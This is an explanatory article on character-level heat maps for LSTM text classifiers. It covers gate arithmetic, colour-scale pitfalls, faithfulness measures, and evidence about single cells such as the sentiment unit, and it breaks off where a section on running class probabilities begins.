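# Heat Maps over Individual Characters in LSTM Text Classifiers

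## Character-level LSTM classifiers and the numbers a heat map can show

A character-level LSTM classifier is a neural network that reads a text one character at a time, carries a memory from each character to the next, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "phishing" and "legitimate" for an email. LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. A heat map is a common way to show what such a network is doing. It displays the text with each character coloured according to some number from inside the network. Several different numbers can be used, and the resulting maps look much alike even though the numbers mean different things.

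### From text to vectors

The network does arithmetic on vectors, so each character must first be converted into one. The simplest method is one-hot encoding, which represents each character by a vector as long as a fixed alphabet, with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. *NLP From Scratch* (Robertson, 2017), a tutorial that trains a small recurrent network to guess which of 18 languages a surname comes from, uses 58 symbols: the upper-case and lower-case letters, a space, four punctuation marks, and an underscore for anything else. The letter "b" becomes (0, 1, 0, 0, …), and the surname "Ahn" becomes a sequence of three such vectors. The code strips accents before encoding, so "Ślusàrski" is encoded as "Slusarski".

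A heat map cannot show information that the encoding discards. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) used an alphabet of 70 characters, ignored everything after the 1,014th character of a text, and turned every symbol outside the alphabet, including blanks, into a vector of zeros. They also found that distinguishing uppercase from lowercase letters usually reduced accuracy, but a network that doesn't distinguish them receives "FREE" and "free" as the same input.

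The alternative to one-hot vectors is a learned embedding, a table that holds a short vector for each character, with values set during training. Chiper and Ionescu (2025) built phishing detectors this way in *Every Character Counts*. Their alphabet has 95 symbols, and their LSTM represents each symbol with 32 numbers. They cut emails to 1,500 characters and pad shorter ones with zeros.

A word-based classifier needs a word list, and a word missing from the list has no vector of its own. *Automatic Classification of Arabic Literature into Historical Eras* (2026), which dates Arabic texts with both word-level and character-level recurrent networks, identifies this as the main weakness of word-level models. Its recurrent models had a vocabulary size of 20,000 for one corpus and 80,000 for a corpus of poetry. Character-based classifiers also cope with deliberate misspelling. If a spammer writes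 "log1n" for "login", the word may be missing from a word-based model's list, but a character-based model still receives five known characters, four of them in their usual places.

Most large language models read subwords, which are frequent strings of a few characters. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), their vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Gemma 3, even though the 256 possible byte values are enough to encode any string.

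A small alphabet makes inputs longer. A typical subword covers about four bytes, so a model that reads bytes has about four times as many positions to process. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Byte models did better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation. Long inputs pose a further difficulty for an LSTM because it processes positions one after another. In a 1,500-character email, whatever the network stored at the first character has to survive 1,499 updates to have any effect at the end.

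### One update, character by character

An LSTM keeps two vectors as it goes. The cell state $c_t$ is its internal memory after character number $t$. The hidden state $h_t$ is a gated version of that memory, and it is the only part that the rest of the network sees. In the standard form, which Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, used for classifying DNA, the update is:

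$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W^g x_t + U^g h_{t-1} + b^g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current character and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous one. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are weights learned in training and are the same at every position. The function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry.

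The vectors $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains that a gate is a multiplier, where a value of zero cuts off the flow and a value of one passes all of it. The input gate controls how much of the candidate content $g_t$ enters the memory, and the output gate controls how much of the memory shows in the hidden state. The forget gate's name is slightly misleading, since a value near one means that the cell keeps what it had. The 1997 design had no forget gate; it was added later. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared eight variants of the architecture over 5,400 training runs and found that the forget gate and the output activation (the $\tanh$ in the last line) were its most critical parts.

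Suppose the network has read "Slusar" in the surname "Slusarski" and the next character is the last "s". With one-hot input, $W^i x_t$ is the column of $W^i$ that belongs to "s". Each letter therefore adds a fixed term to every gate's pre-activation, wherever the letter occurs. The context comes in through $U^i h_{t-1}$, which carries what the network retained from "Slusar".

In an invented example, a single memory cell has an old value of 0.5, and the sums inside the four brackets are 2 for the input gate, 1 for the forget gate, 0 for the output gate and 1 for the candidate. The input gate is then 0.88, the forget gate 0.73, the output gate 0.50 and the candidate 0.76. The forget gate reduces the old value to 0.37, the new letter adds 0.67, and the cell now holds 1.04. Its squashed value $\tanh(1.04)$ is 0.78, and the hidden state is half of that, 0.39. A heat map could colour the letter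 by any of these last three numbers, and they can differ greatly. If the output gate were 0.02, the hidden state would be close to zero while the cell still held 1.04.

Saturation matters for methods that use gradients, which measure the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. A gate is saturated when its sum is so large or so negative that the gate is near 1 or 0, where the curve of $\sigma$ is almost flat. The slope is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is at 0.99. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, counted a gate as saturated below 0.1 or above 0.9. A saturated gate may be doing something essential, such as preserving a memory, and still have a gradient near zero.

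### From hidden states to a class

The last part of the network, the classification head, turns hidden states into class probabilities. It starts with a linear layer, which computes one score per class, the logit: $z_k = v_k \cdot h + d_k$, where $h$ is a summary vector of the text and $v_k$ and $d_k$ are trained weights for class $k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

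$$
p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}
$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and they barely change once one logit is far ahead. With two classes, a logit lead of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. A map drawn from probabilities will therefore look flat in places where a map drawn from logits still shows large changes. Before training, the probabilities can be nearly uniform. Robertson prints an untrained network's output for the name "Albert", and all 18 log-probabilities lie between −2.78 and −3.02, close to the −2.89 of a uniform guess. The network's top answer is Czech, at 6 percent.

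How a classifier computes the summary vector $h$ affects what a map of the hidden states can mean. Robertson uses the last hidden state of a plain recurrent network, and replacing that network with an LSTM is one of the exercises. An early letter then affects the classification only through the information that remains in the last state. Lanchantin and colleagues and Chiper and Ionescu average all the hidden states instead, which makes each logit a sum of one term per position. A heat map can colour each character by its term, but that term also reflects the earlier characters, because the hidden state at each position depends on everything before it.

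Many classifiers are bidirectional, meaning that one LSTM reads the text forwards, a second reads it backwards, and the head receives both results joined into one vector. PyTorch's *LSTM* reference page notes that the output at the last position of the text combines the forward network's final state with the backward network's first state. A programmer who uses that output as a summary therefore gets a backward half based on only one character. The joined state at a character in the middle depends on the whole text, so a heat map of it no longer reflects only the text read so far.

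The remaining arrangement labels every position instead of using a summary. Greff and colleagues used it for speech, where a bidirectional LSTM assigns each short slice of audio to one of 61 speech sounds. A similar task in text is finding word boundaries in Thai, which is written without spaces between words. *LATTE-WordSeg-Lite* (2026) describes training labels that give, for each character, the probability that a word starts there. Most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but in one example phrase a possible break inside the word for "villagers" gets 0.23. Colouring the characters by these probabilities produces a heat map, although they were not intended as an explanation.

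### Four numbers, four questions

Nearly all the coloured text in this field comes from one of four quantities.

| Map | Number behind the colour | Question it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Cell map | Value of one memory cell or hidden unit after the network reads the character | What does this unit hold at this point? |
| Running class probability | Probability of a class after the network reads only the prefix, meaning the text from its first character up to this one | What would the answer be if the text stopped here? |
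| Attribution map | Estimate of the character's contribution to the final class score | How much did this character matter to the answer for the whole text? |
| Per-character label | Output of a head with a training target at every character | Which class does this character itself belong to? |

Suppose a classifier assigns "Slusarski" to Polish, and its running class probability stays low through "Slusars" and then jumps at "k". A heat map of this probability colours the "k" because the evidence became sufficient there, but the jump also depends on the "s" before it, and perhaps on the whole stem, so it does not show that "k" is a Polish letter. An attribution map of the same decision may spread the credit over "s", "k" and "i" because it is computed backwards from the final output, so the two maps can differ at nearly every letter and both be correct.

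A map of a single cell's activation is less directly tied to the classifier's decision than an attribution map is. Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that switched on inside quotation marks, but their network predicted the next character rather than classifying text. In a classifier, a cell with an equally tidy pattern may have almost no weight in the classification head. Per-character labels are themselves outputs, and each label is a small decision that could have its own attribution map.

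The quantities also differ in how much computation and judgement they need. A single pass over the text gives the cell values. It also gives the running class probability if the network reads in one direction and classifies from its last hidden state, because the head can be applied at every position. In a bidirectional network, the backward half has to start again from the end of each prefix, which for 1,500 characters means 1,125,750 backward updates instead of 1,500. Lanchantin and colleagues, who introduced the running class probability in 2016 as the "temporal output score", fed their networks increasingly long prefixes of a DNA sequence, then did the same from the other end. The running class probability is exact in both kinds of network. An attribution, by contrast, depends on how someone chooses to define "contribution", and the competing formulas give different maps for the same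 network and text.

### What the colours do

The colour scale can greatly change how a heat map presents the same scores. For example, three characters might have attribution scores of +0.6, −0.6 and +0.1 for the class "phishing". A two-sided scale gives the first two strong, opposite colours. If the map shows absolute values, they get the same colour, so evidence for phishing looks the same as evidence against it. If the map shows only positive values, the second character is left blank and appears to matter less than the third.

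All three conventions are in use. Karpathy and colleagues coloured $\tanh(c)$ on a two-sided scale, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Lanchantin and colleagues took absolute values for their attribution maps because they wanted to know how important each DNA letter was, regardless of direction. Chiper and Ionescu set negative values to zero and used only shades of red, so their map of a phishing email leaves uncoloured the passages that counted as evidence against phishing.

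Red has no settled meaning. It marks negative values in the cell maps of Karpathy and colleagues, but positive influence in the phishing maps and in the charts of SHAP, a widely used attribution library. In *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022) complain that one type of SHAP chart has no legend explaining its start and end values, so people have to consult the documentation to read it.

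The sign in a cell map is arbitrary in a stronger sense. Negating all the weights that produce one cell's candidate content, along with the weights that read its hidden value, swaps red and blue in that cell's map but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Interpreting a blue stretch therefore requires checking what the rest of the network does with that cell.

Many programs divide each score by the largest in its text, so the top-scoring character gets the darkest shade. This shows which characters rank highest within a text, but it makes a text whose top score is 0.02 look as vivid as one whose top score is 2.0. A reader who flips through examples will then see what looks like strong evidence everywhere. A common scale is better for comparing texts, though one extreme text can leave the others nearly white. Running class probabilities always range from 0 to 1, but their neutral point depends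 on the number of classes. An uninformed guess is 0.5 with two classes and about 0.06 with Robertson's eighteen.

### Faithful and plausible maps

A heat map can misrepresent the network even if its scale is sensible and its legend is clear. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

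A phishing classifier can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, if all the phishing emails came from one archive that put two blank spaces before every line break, the network could learn to detect the double space. A heat map that highlights "verify your password" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the two blank spaces, which most people would take for a bug.

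Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with these maps than without them, because a sensible-looking map is a sign of a correct answer. Yet the colours have nothing to do with how the classifier works. They conclude that neither human ratings of a map nor the success of its users can measure faithfulness.

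Two recent papers support the separation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines training methods that use explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts. In its controlled tests, more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on the shortcut, nor did better behaviour imply more plausible explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers systems that put a network's internal activity into words, and notes that the words could be a perfectly accurate code that no human can read.

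Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter more than others, and the obvious test of its faithfulness is to delete characters and see how the score changes. They note that such maps assume the parts contribute independently of one another. That assumption can hold only approximately in an LSTM, where gates computed from one character multiply content from another. This is one reason they want faithfulness measured by degrees rather than as a yes or no.

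The measures themselves can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of them work by deletion. Write $s(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on text $x$, and $R$ for the characters that the map marks as important:

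$$
\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)
$$

A good map has low sufficiency, meaning the marked characters alone nearly reproduce the model's score, and high comprehensiveness, meaning the score drops when they are removed. The third measure, infidelity, applies to maps with numerical scores. To compute it, one changes the input in many random ways, uses the map to predict each change in the model's score, and averages the squared errors.

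Sufficiency (lower is better) and comprehensiveness (higher is better) can disagree about which of two heat maps is more faithful. Suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to an email's score if it contains at least one exclamation mark and 0.3 if it contains a percent sign. An email with two exclamation marks and one percent sign then scores 0.9. One map marks only the first exclamation mark. Keeping only that character gives a score of 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Deleting it leaves the score at 0.9 because the second exclamation mark is still there, so comprehensiveness is 0. Another map marks only the percent sign, which gives a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. The first map is therefore better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Text is full of such repetition, so a character map's faithfulness score means little unless the test is named.

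## Maps of a single memory cell, from quote detection to sentiment

The best-known cell maps come from language models, which predict the next character, so it takes further argument to apply them to classifiers.

### Quote cells and line counters

Karpathy and colleagues trained their networks on *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters, and the source code of the Linux kernel, which has about 6.2 million. After each character, the network gave a probability for every possible next character. The texts had no labels for quotations, lines or brackets. The researchers then coloured passages by $\tanh(c)$ for one cell at a time and looked for recognisable patterns.

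One cell tracked the length of the line. Its value was high after a line break and fell slowly with each character until the next one. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an "if" in the code, or inside comments and strings, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. All of this helps predict the next character. For example, the lines of the *War and Peace* file break about every 70 characters, and a closing quotation mark is likely only when a quotation is open.

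One map shows the quote cell staying on through a quotation of about 230 characters. This is surprising because training traced each error back through only 100 characters of text to adjust the weights, so an error at the closing quotation mark could not directly correct how the network had processed the opening one. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and that its behaviour then generalised to longer ones.

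If nothing else feeds the cell, its value is multiplied by the forget gate's value $f$ at every character, so the fraction left after 230 characters is $f^{230}$. That is 0.79 when $f$ is 0.999, 0.10 when it is 0.99, and less than 0.00001 when it is 0.95. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, which they call nearly perfect integrators, but such a cell can still lose its value over a long quotation. A cell might instead renew its value at every character through the input gate, using information that other cells hold. The map would look the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the coloured cell stores the value itself or copies it from other cells.

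Separate evidence indicates that the network as a whole kept such information. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a statistical model that predicts from only the last 20 characters. On closing braces in the Linux code, the LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew up to a distance of about 60 characters and then slowly declined. It was also clearly better at predicting line breaks in *War and Peace*, and the researchers remark that the line-length cell looks well suited to that task. Showing that the cell contributes to this advantage would require switching it off and checking whether the line-break predictions got worse, an experiment they do not report.

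Most cells had no readable pattern. Karpathy estimated that about 5 percent of all cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. In a network with three layers of 512 cells, that would be about 77 of 1,536.

A classifier may have fewer cells of this kind than a language model, or different ones. A language model receives an error signal at every character, so it learns to store almost anything that helps with spelling, punctuation or layout, whereas a classifier usually receives one error signal per text. A phishing classifier would learn a quote cell only if tracking quotations helped, directly or indirectly, to separate phishing emails from legitimate ones.

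### Patterns across many cells

A map of one cell misses whatever the network stores as a pattern across several cells. One large heat map with a row for each cell is a poor solution. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) object in *LSTMVis* that such a map scales badly as the number of cells grows and that colour is a poor way to show exact values. The map also makes neighbouring rows look related, although the order of the cells is arbitrary.

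Their tool, also called LSTMVis, draws each cell as a line that runs along the text. The user marks a stretch of text and sets a threshold, and the tool selects the cells that stay above the threshold throughout the stretch. It then searches a large dataset for other passages where the same cells are on together, and it can show annotations such as parts of speech beside the matches. Suppose a user marks a quotation and the tool selects six cells. If the best matches are all quotations, they support the idea that these cells detect quotations. If half are long sentences with no quotation, the idea needs revising. Because the user didn't pick the matches, they are better evidence than a single striking example. However, the tool only observes the network and does not change it.

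Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) studied whole hidden-state vectors rather than individual cells in *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*. They trained a three-layer LSTM on *War and Peace*, recorded all 512 values of the top layer's hidden state at each space or line break, and clustered the positions by the similarity of these vectors. One cluster contained about 90 percent of the modal verbs, such as "will" and "could", along with a few other words such as "just". Another contained the possessive "'s" but not the "'s" in "it's". Although the network had seen only characters, its hidden state separated grammatical categories, and it could do so without any one unit representing "modal verb".

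Hiebert and colleagues write that they chose their example clusters to illustrate interesting patterns, not as typical cases. Overall, 71 percent of the clusters either contained only one or two different words or simply reflected the preceding punctuation.

### The sentiment unit

The best-known single cell comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The model read one byte at a time, which in ordinary English text is one character. It had a single layer of 4,096 units and was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant that learned faster in their trials. Training took about a month.

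They then used the finished model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The network read a review to the end, and a small linear classifier computed a probability from the final cell state:

$$
p(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j=1}^{4096} w_j \tanh(c_{T,j})\Big)
$$

Here $c_{T,j}$ is the value of cell $j$ after the last byte, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are the only parameters learned from labelled reviews. Training penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. The classifier reached 91.8 percent accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, where the previous best was 90.2 percent. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, then found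 one that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

On long film reviews from IMDB, the final values of this unit form two humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on that value classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit held almost all the information the model retained about sentiment.

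OpenAI's cell map colours each character from red for negative to green for positive. The colour shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". OpenAI also points to a sentence ending in "got lost in the film". The unit turns more negative after "lost" and then drops by a larger amount at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. The colour shows the level that the unit has reached, not the importance of each character, so this larger drop doesn't mean that the last few characters were the most damning part of the sentence. The network may make its full update only at the end of a sentence.

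This map shows the classifier's decision more directly than most cell maps do. When the classifier is a threshold on this one unit, the colour of the last character determines the class, and the colour of each earlier character shows which class the classifier would have chosen if the review had ended there. In the full classifier, the unit is one of up to 4,096 terms in a sum.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. At each step, the model chose a next character according to its own probabilities, then read that character before choosing another. At +1 it produced reviews such as one that begins "Best hammock ever!" At −1 it produced complaints about missing parts and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, which the researchers suggest may reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumbered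 one-star reviews by more than five to one. They print a handful of random samples for each setting and don't count how often the steering worked. The experiment is still a much stronger kind of evidence than a coloured review, because changing the unit changed the text.

### Classification without the sentiment unit

If the unit held almost all of the information about sentiment, a classifier without it should do badly. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this with the weights that Radford and colleagues had released. They trained the linear classifier three times on each of four datasets: with all the units, without the sentiment unit, and with only the sentiment unit. Three of the datasets consist of short texts, and the fourth consists of IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long. The table gives the percentage of test texts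 that each classifier got right.

| Dataset | All units | Without the sentiment unit | Sentiment unit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes short reviews | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB long reviews | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the network's best-known unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on the Treebank rose slightly. The other 4,095 units evidently contained enough information about sentiment to replace it.

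The last column also qualifies the original claim. Radford and colleagues compared the single unit with the full set on IMDB, the dataset in this table where the two are closest. Using the unit alone produces about 11 percent more mistakes on IMDB and about 39 percent more on the Treebank, where the error rate rises from 8.24 to 11.48 percent.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on the Treebank. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit. Each draw had only a 2.4 percent chance of including that unit, so its presence can't explain the result. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares 100 units with one, and 88 percent accuracy from a single unit is still remarkable. But the result refutes the idea that the unit held nearly all the sentiment information.

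Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after each deletion, so they measured whether the information was available in other units, not whether the original classifier used the deleted unit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier computes its score as four times the sentiment unit and gives every other unit a weight of zero. A review that leaves the unit at 0.7 gets a score of 2.8 and a probability of 0.94. Setting the unit to zero without retraining lowers the probability to 0.50, because this classifier depends entirely on that unit. A new classifier trained on the remaining units might still give the same review a probability of 0.93.

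Their deletion also left the LSTM itself unchanged. They removed the unit from the values passed to the classifier, after the network had read the whole text with the unit intact. At each step, an LSTM's gates use the previous hidden values of all the units, so other units may have picked up information from the sentiment unit. Testing whether the network could follow sentiment without that unit would require disabling it while the network was reading.

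Two more of their results affect how to read the map. When they trained a similar network, they again found a strong sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign, so the same colour scale would show praise in red. They also found that adding "Wonderful" to the end of each test text lowered accuracy on the Treebank from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, while adding "Terrible" lowered it to 72.16 percent. One added word hardly affected accuracy on the long IMDB reviews, but ten lowered it to between 50 and 54 percent. The classifier uses only the final cell state, and a word at the end can overwrite much of the information the network had accumulated, so a review can be green almost throughout and still be classified as negative because of its last word. When the classifier instead used the average of the states over the whole text, an added word made almost no difference, but accuracy without added words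 was lower on the three short datasets.

### Correlation, decodable information and use

These experiments involve three different claims about a cell. Suppose a phishing classifier has a cell whose map turns blue inside web addresses.

The weakest claim is that the cell's value correlates with being inside a web address. A few coloured emails can suggest this, and a count over many emails can establish it. The cell may still be responding to something else, such as a long run of characters without a space, since nearly all web addresses are such runs. Distinguishing the two explanations requires texts with only one of these features, such as emails with long order numbers or web addresses broken by a space.

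A stronger claim is that someone can decode the property from the network's internal state. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict "inside an address" from the cell values. A probe can find information spread over hundreds of cells, which no map of one cell would show. But a flexible enough probe may itself learn to recognise addresses from traces of the recent characters. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes some defences, including varying the probe's capacity and training the same probe on shuffled labels to see how well it can fit them. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present in the cell values.

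The strongest claim is that the classifier uses the cell in its decision, and testing this requires an intervention. One way is to hold the cell at its average value $\bar c_j$ while the network reads the email, then compare the logit for phishing with the original one:

$$
\Delta_j = z_k(x) - z_k\big(x \,;\; c_{t,j} = \bar c_j \text{ at every } t\big)
$$

If $\Delta_j$ is large, the cell affects the decision on this email. If it is near zero on all the emails that contain addresses, the classifier doesn't need the cell, even if the cell's map looks tidy. Replacing the cell's value with its average is often better than replacing it with zero, because a cell that normally stays near 0.9 may never reach zero in ordinary use, and the network could react to the unusual value itself.

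Tests of this kind appeared soon after the first cell maps. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) erased one dimension of a network's internal vectors, or one word of the input, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. If an erasure lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the label's log-likelihood falls from −0.11 to −0.51.

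Recent experiments on larger networks show that being able to decode information from a network's internal values does not always indicate whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-reading transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the positions that represent the objects, but replacing the values there no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the values did change the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

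*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares the features a probe weights heavily with those that affect the model's answers, using Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter Google language model. Tiwari and colleagues started with an existing probe for whether a statement is true and split the model's internal activity into 16,384 features. They ranked these features twice, first by how strongly the probe weighted them and then by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1 percent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the first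 two figures moved closer together, to about 12 and 8.5 percent. The features a probe weights heavily therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to what the model uses.

Interventions can also mislead. If a network has two routes to the same answer, each sufficient alone, disabling one doesn't change the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this redundancy as a basic difficulty for all methods that switch parts off. Donnelly and Roegiest's results suggest that an LSTM's information about sentiment is redundant in this way. If disabling one cell has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the cell doesn't matter until someone has also disabled the likely substitutes.

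On this scale, there is evidence of correlation for Karpathy and colleagues' quote cell. There is good evidence that the sentiment unit correlates with sentiment and contains decodable information about it, and some evidence that the model uses the unit when writing reviews. A classifier that puts a threshold on the unit uses it by construction. Neither the map nor the retraining experiment measures how much the full 4,096-unit classifier used the unit, which depends on that classifier's weights.

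### Choosing the cells and the examples

For published cell maps, researchers usually pick a few cells out of hundreds or thousands, then pick texts on which those cells behave clearly. Karpathy and colleagues present their maps as examples of interpretable cells. Radford and colleagues chose the six reviews in their map at random, but from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews. This selection is reasonable for showing that such cells exist, but readers can't tell from the maps how common such cells are or how a cell behaves on an average text.

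Searching through many cells also produces false discoveries. If one tests 4,096 units for a correlation with sentiment and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, about 205 units should pass even if none is related to sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently meaningful brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. It gives BERT random weights, so the model has learned nothing, and still finds components of its activity that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews.

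The usual statistical corrections would remove those weak correlations, but the sentiment unit would easily pass them. The evidence for a cell judged by eye on three passages is much weaker. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, which would be an easy check for cell maps. Even an untrained LSTM carries values from one character to the next, so its maps can also show smooth stretches of colour that seem to begin and end at meaningful places.

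A pattern can also be real in one collection of texts and absent from another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took a random sample of BERT's units and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each one. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The same unit seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date, when the sentences came from Wikipedia, and to people taking things out of pockets and bags when they came from novels. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have reached a clear but wrong conclusion about the unit.

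Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing how the set was chosen. Both people found a pattern for 80 percent of the units and 82 percent of random directions (arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units), but for only 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

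This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to be near one another and share a topic. Each dataset fills its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the dataset. Annotators also differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. However, for 1.9 percent of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the unit's value rose. By chance, 1.7 percent of pairs would show such a trend in a single dataset, and almost none would in all four.

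Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and this applies directly to LSTM cells. A cell that seems to detect quotations in *War and Peace* might be detecting dialogue, and testing it on newspaper text that quotes documents would help distinguish the two. The sentiment unit has passed tests on several datasets, but all of them consist of reviews.

### Single units in recent work

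Research on single units has continued in transformers, with more mixed results than the BERT study alone suggests. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found both units with one clear meaning and features spread across many units that each also respond to unrelated things.

Some current methods describe units automatically and then grade the descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) has a simulator predict a unit's activity on new texts from a verbal description alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Testing on texts that the description did not draw on guards against hand-picked examples. But the score still measures only correlation, so "on inside quotation marks" could score very well for a cell that the classification head ignores. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives mathematical conditions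 under which one can trust the concept that such a method assigns to a unit.

The best recent evidence in favour of units comes from interventions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, regardless of whether a person could read the units' activity. They then set all the other units to their average values to check whether the model still preferred the right verb. In a second test, they set only the top units to their averages to check whether the preference disappeared. About 200 units were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which is a small part of the model but far more than the one unit that a cell map displays.

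Arora and colleagues got this result with the values inside the model's processing blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. They needed about 100 times as many units when they used the blocks' outputs, where no such function is applied. They suspect that this function makes individual units meaningful. An LSTM also acts on each unit separately, because its gates multiply the cell state entry by entry. Radford and colleagues had already suggested that this might be why sentiment ended up in a single cell. Mixing an LSTM's cells would generally change what the network computes. This gives some reason to expect readable cells more often in an LSTM than in BERT's final layer, where random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units, but none of these studies tested that comparison.

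Later language models seem to spread sentiment across many units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction, a weighted mixture of many units, captures most of it across a range of models, and that intervening along that direction changed the models' behaviour. The corresponding map for an LSTM would colour each character by a weighted sum of all the cells' values. With the classifier's own weights, that sum is the class score after each character.

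## Class probability after each character in DNA and heartbeat classifiers

Applying the softmax to those class scores gives the running class probability, the probability the classifier would report if the text ended at the current character. The most informative tests of this map used DNA and heartbeat classifiers.

### When one pass is enough

For a classifier that uses its last hidden state, the running class probability after character number $t$ is:

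$$
p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)
$$

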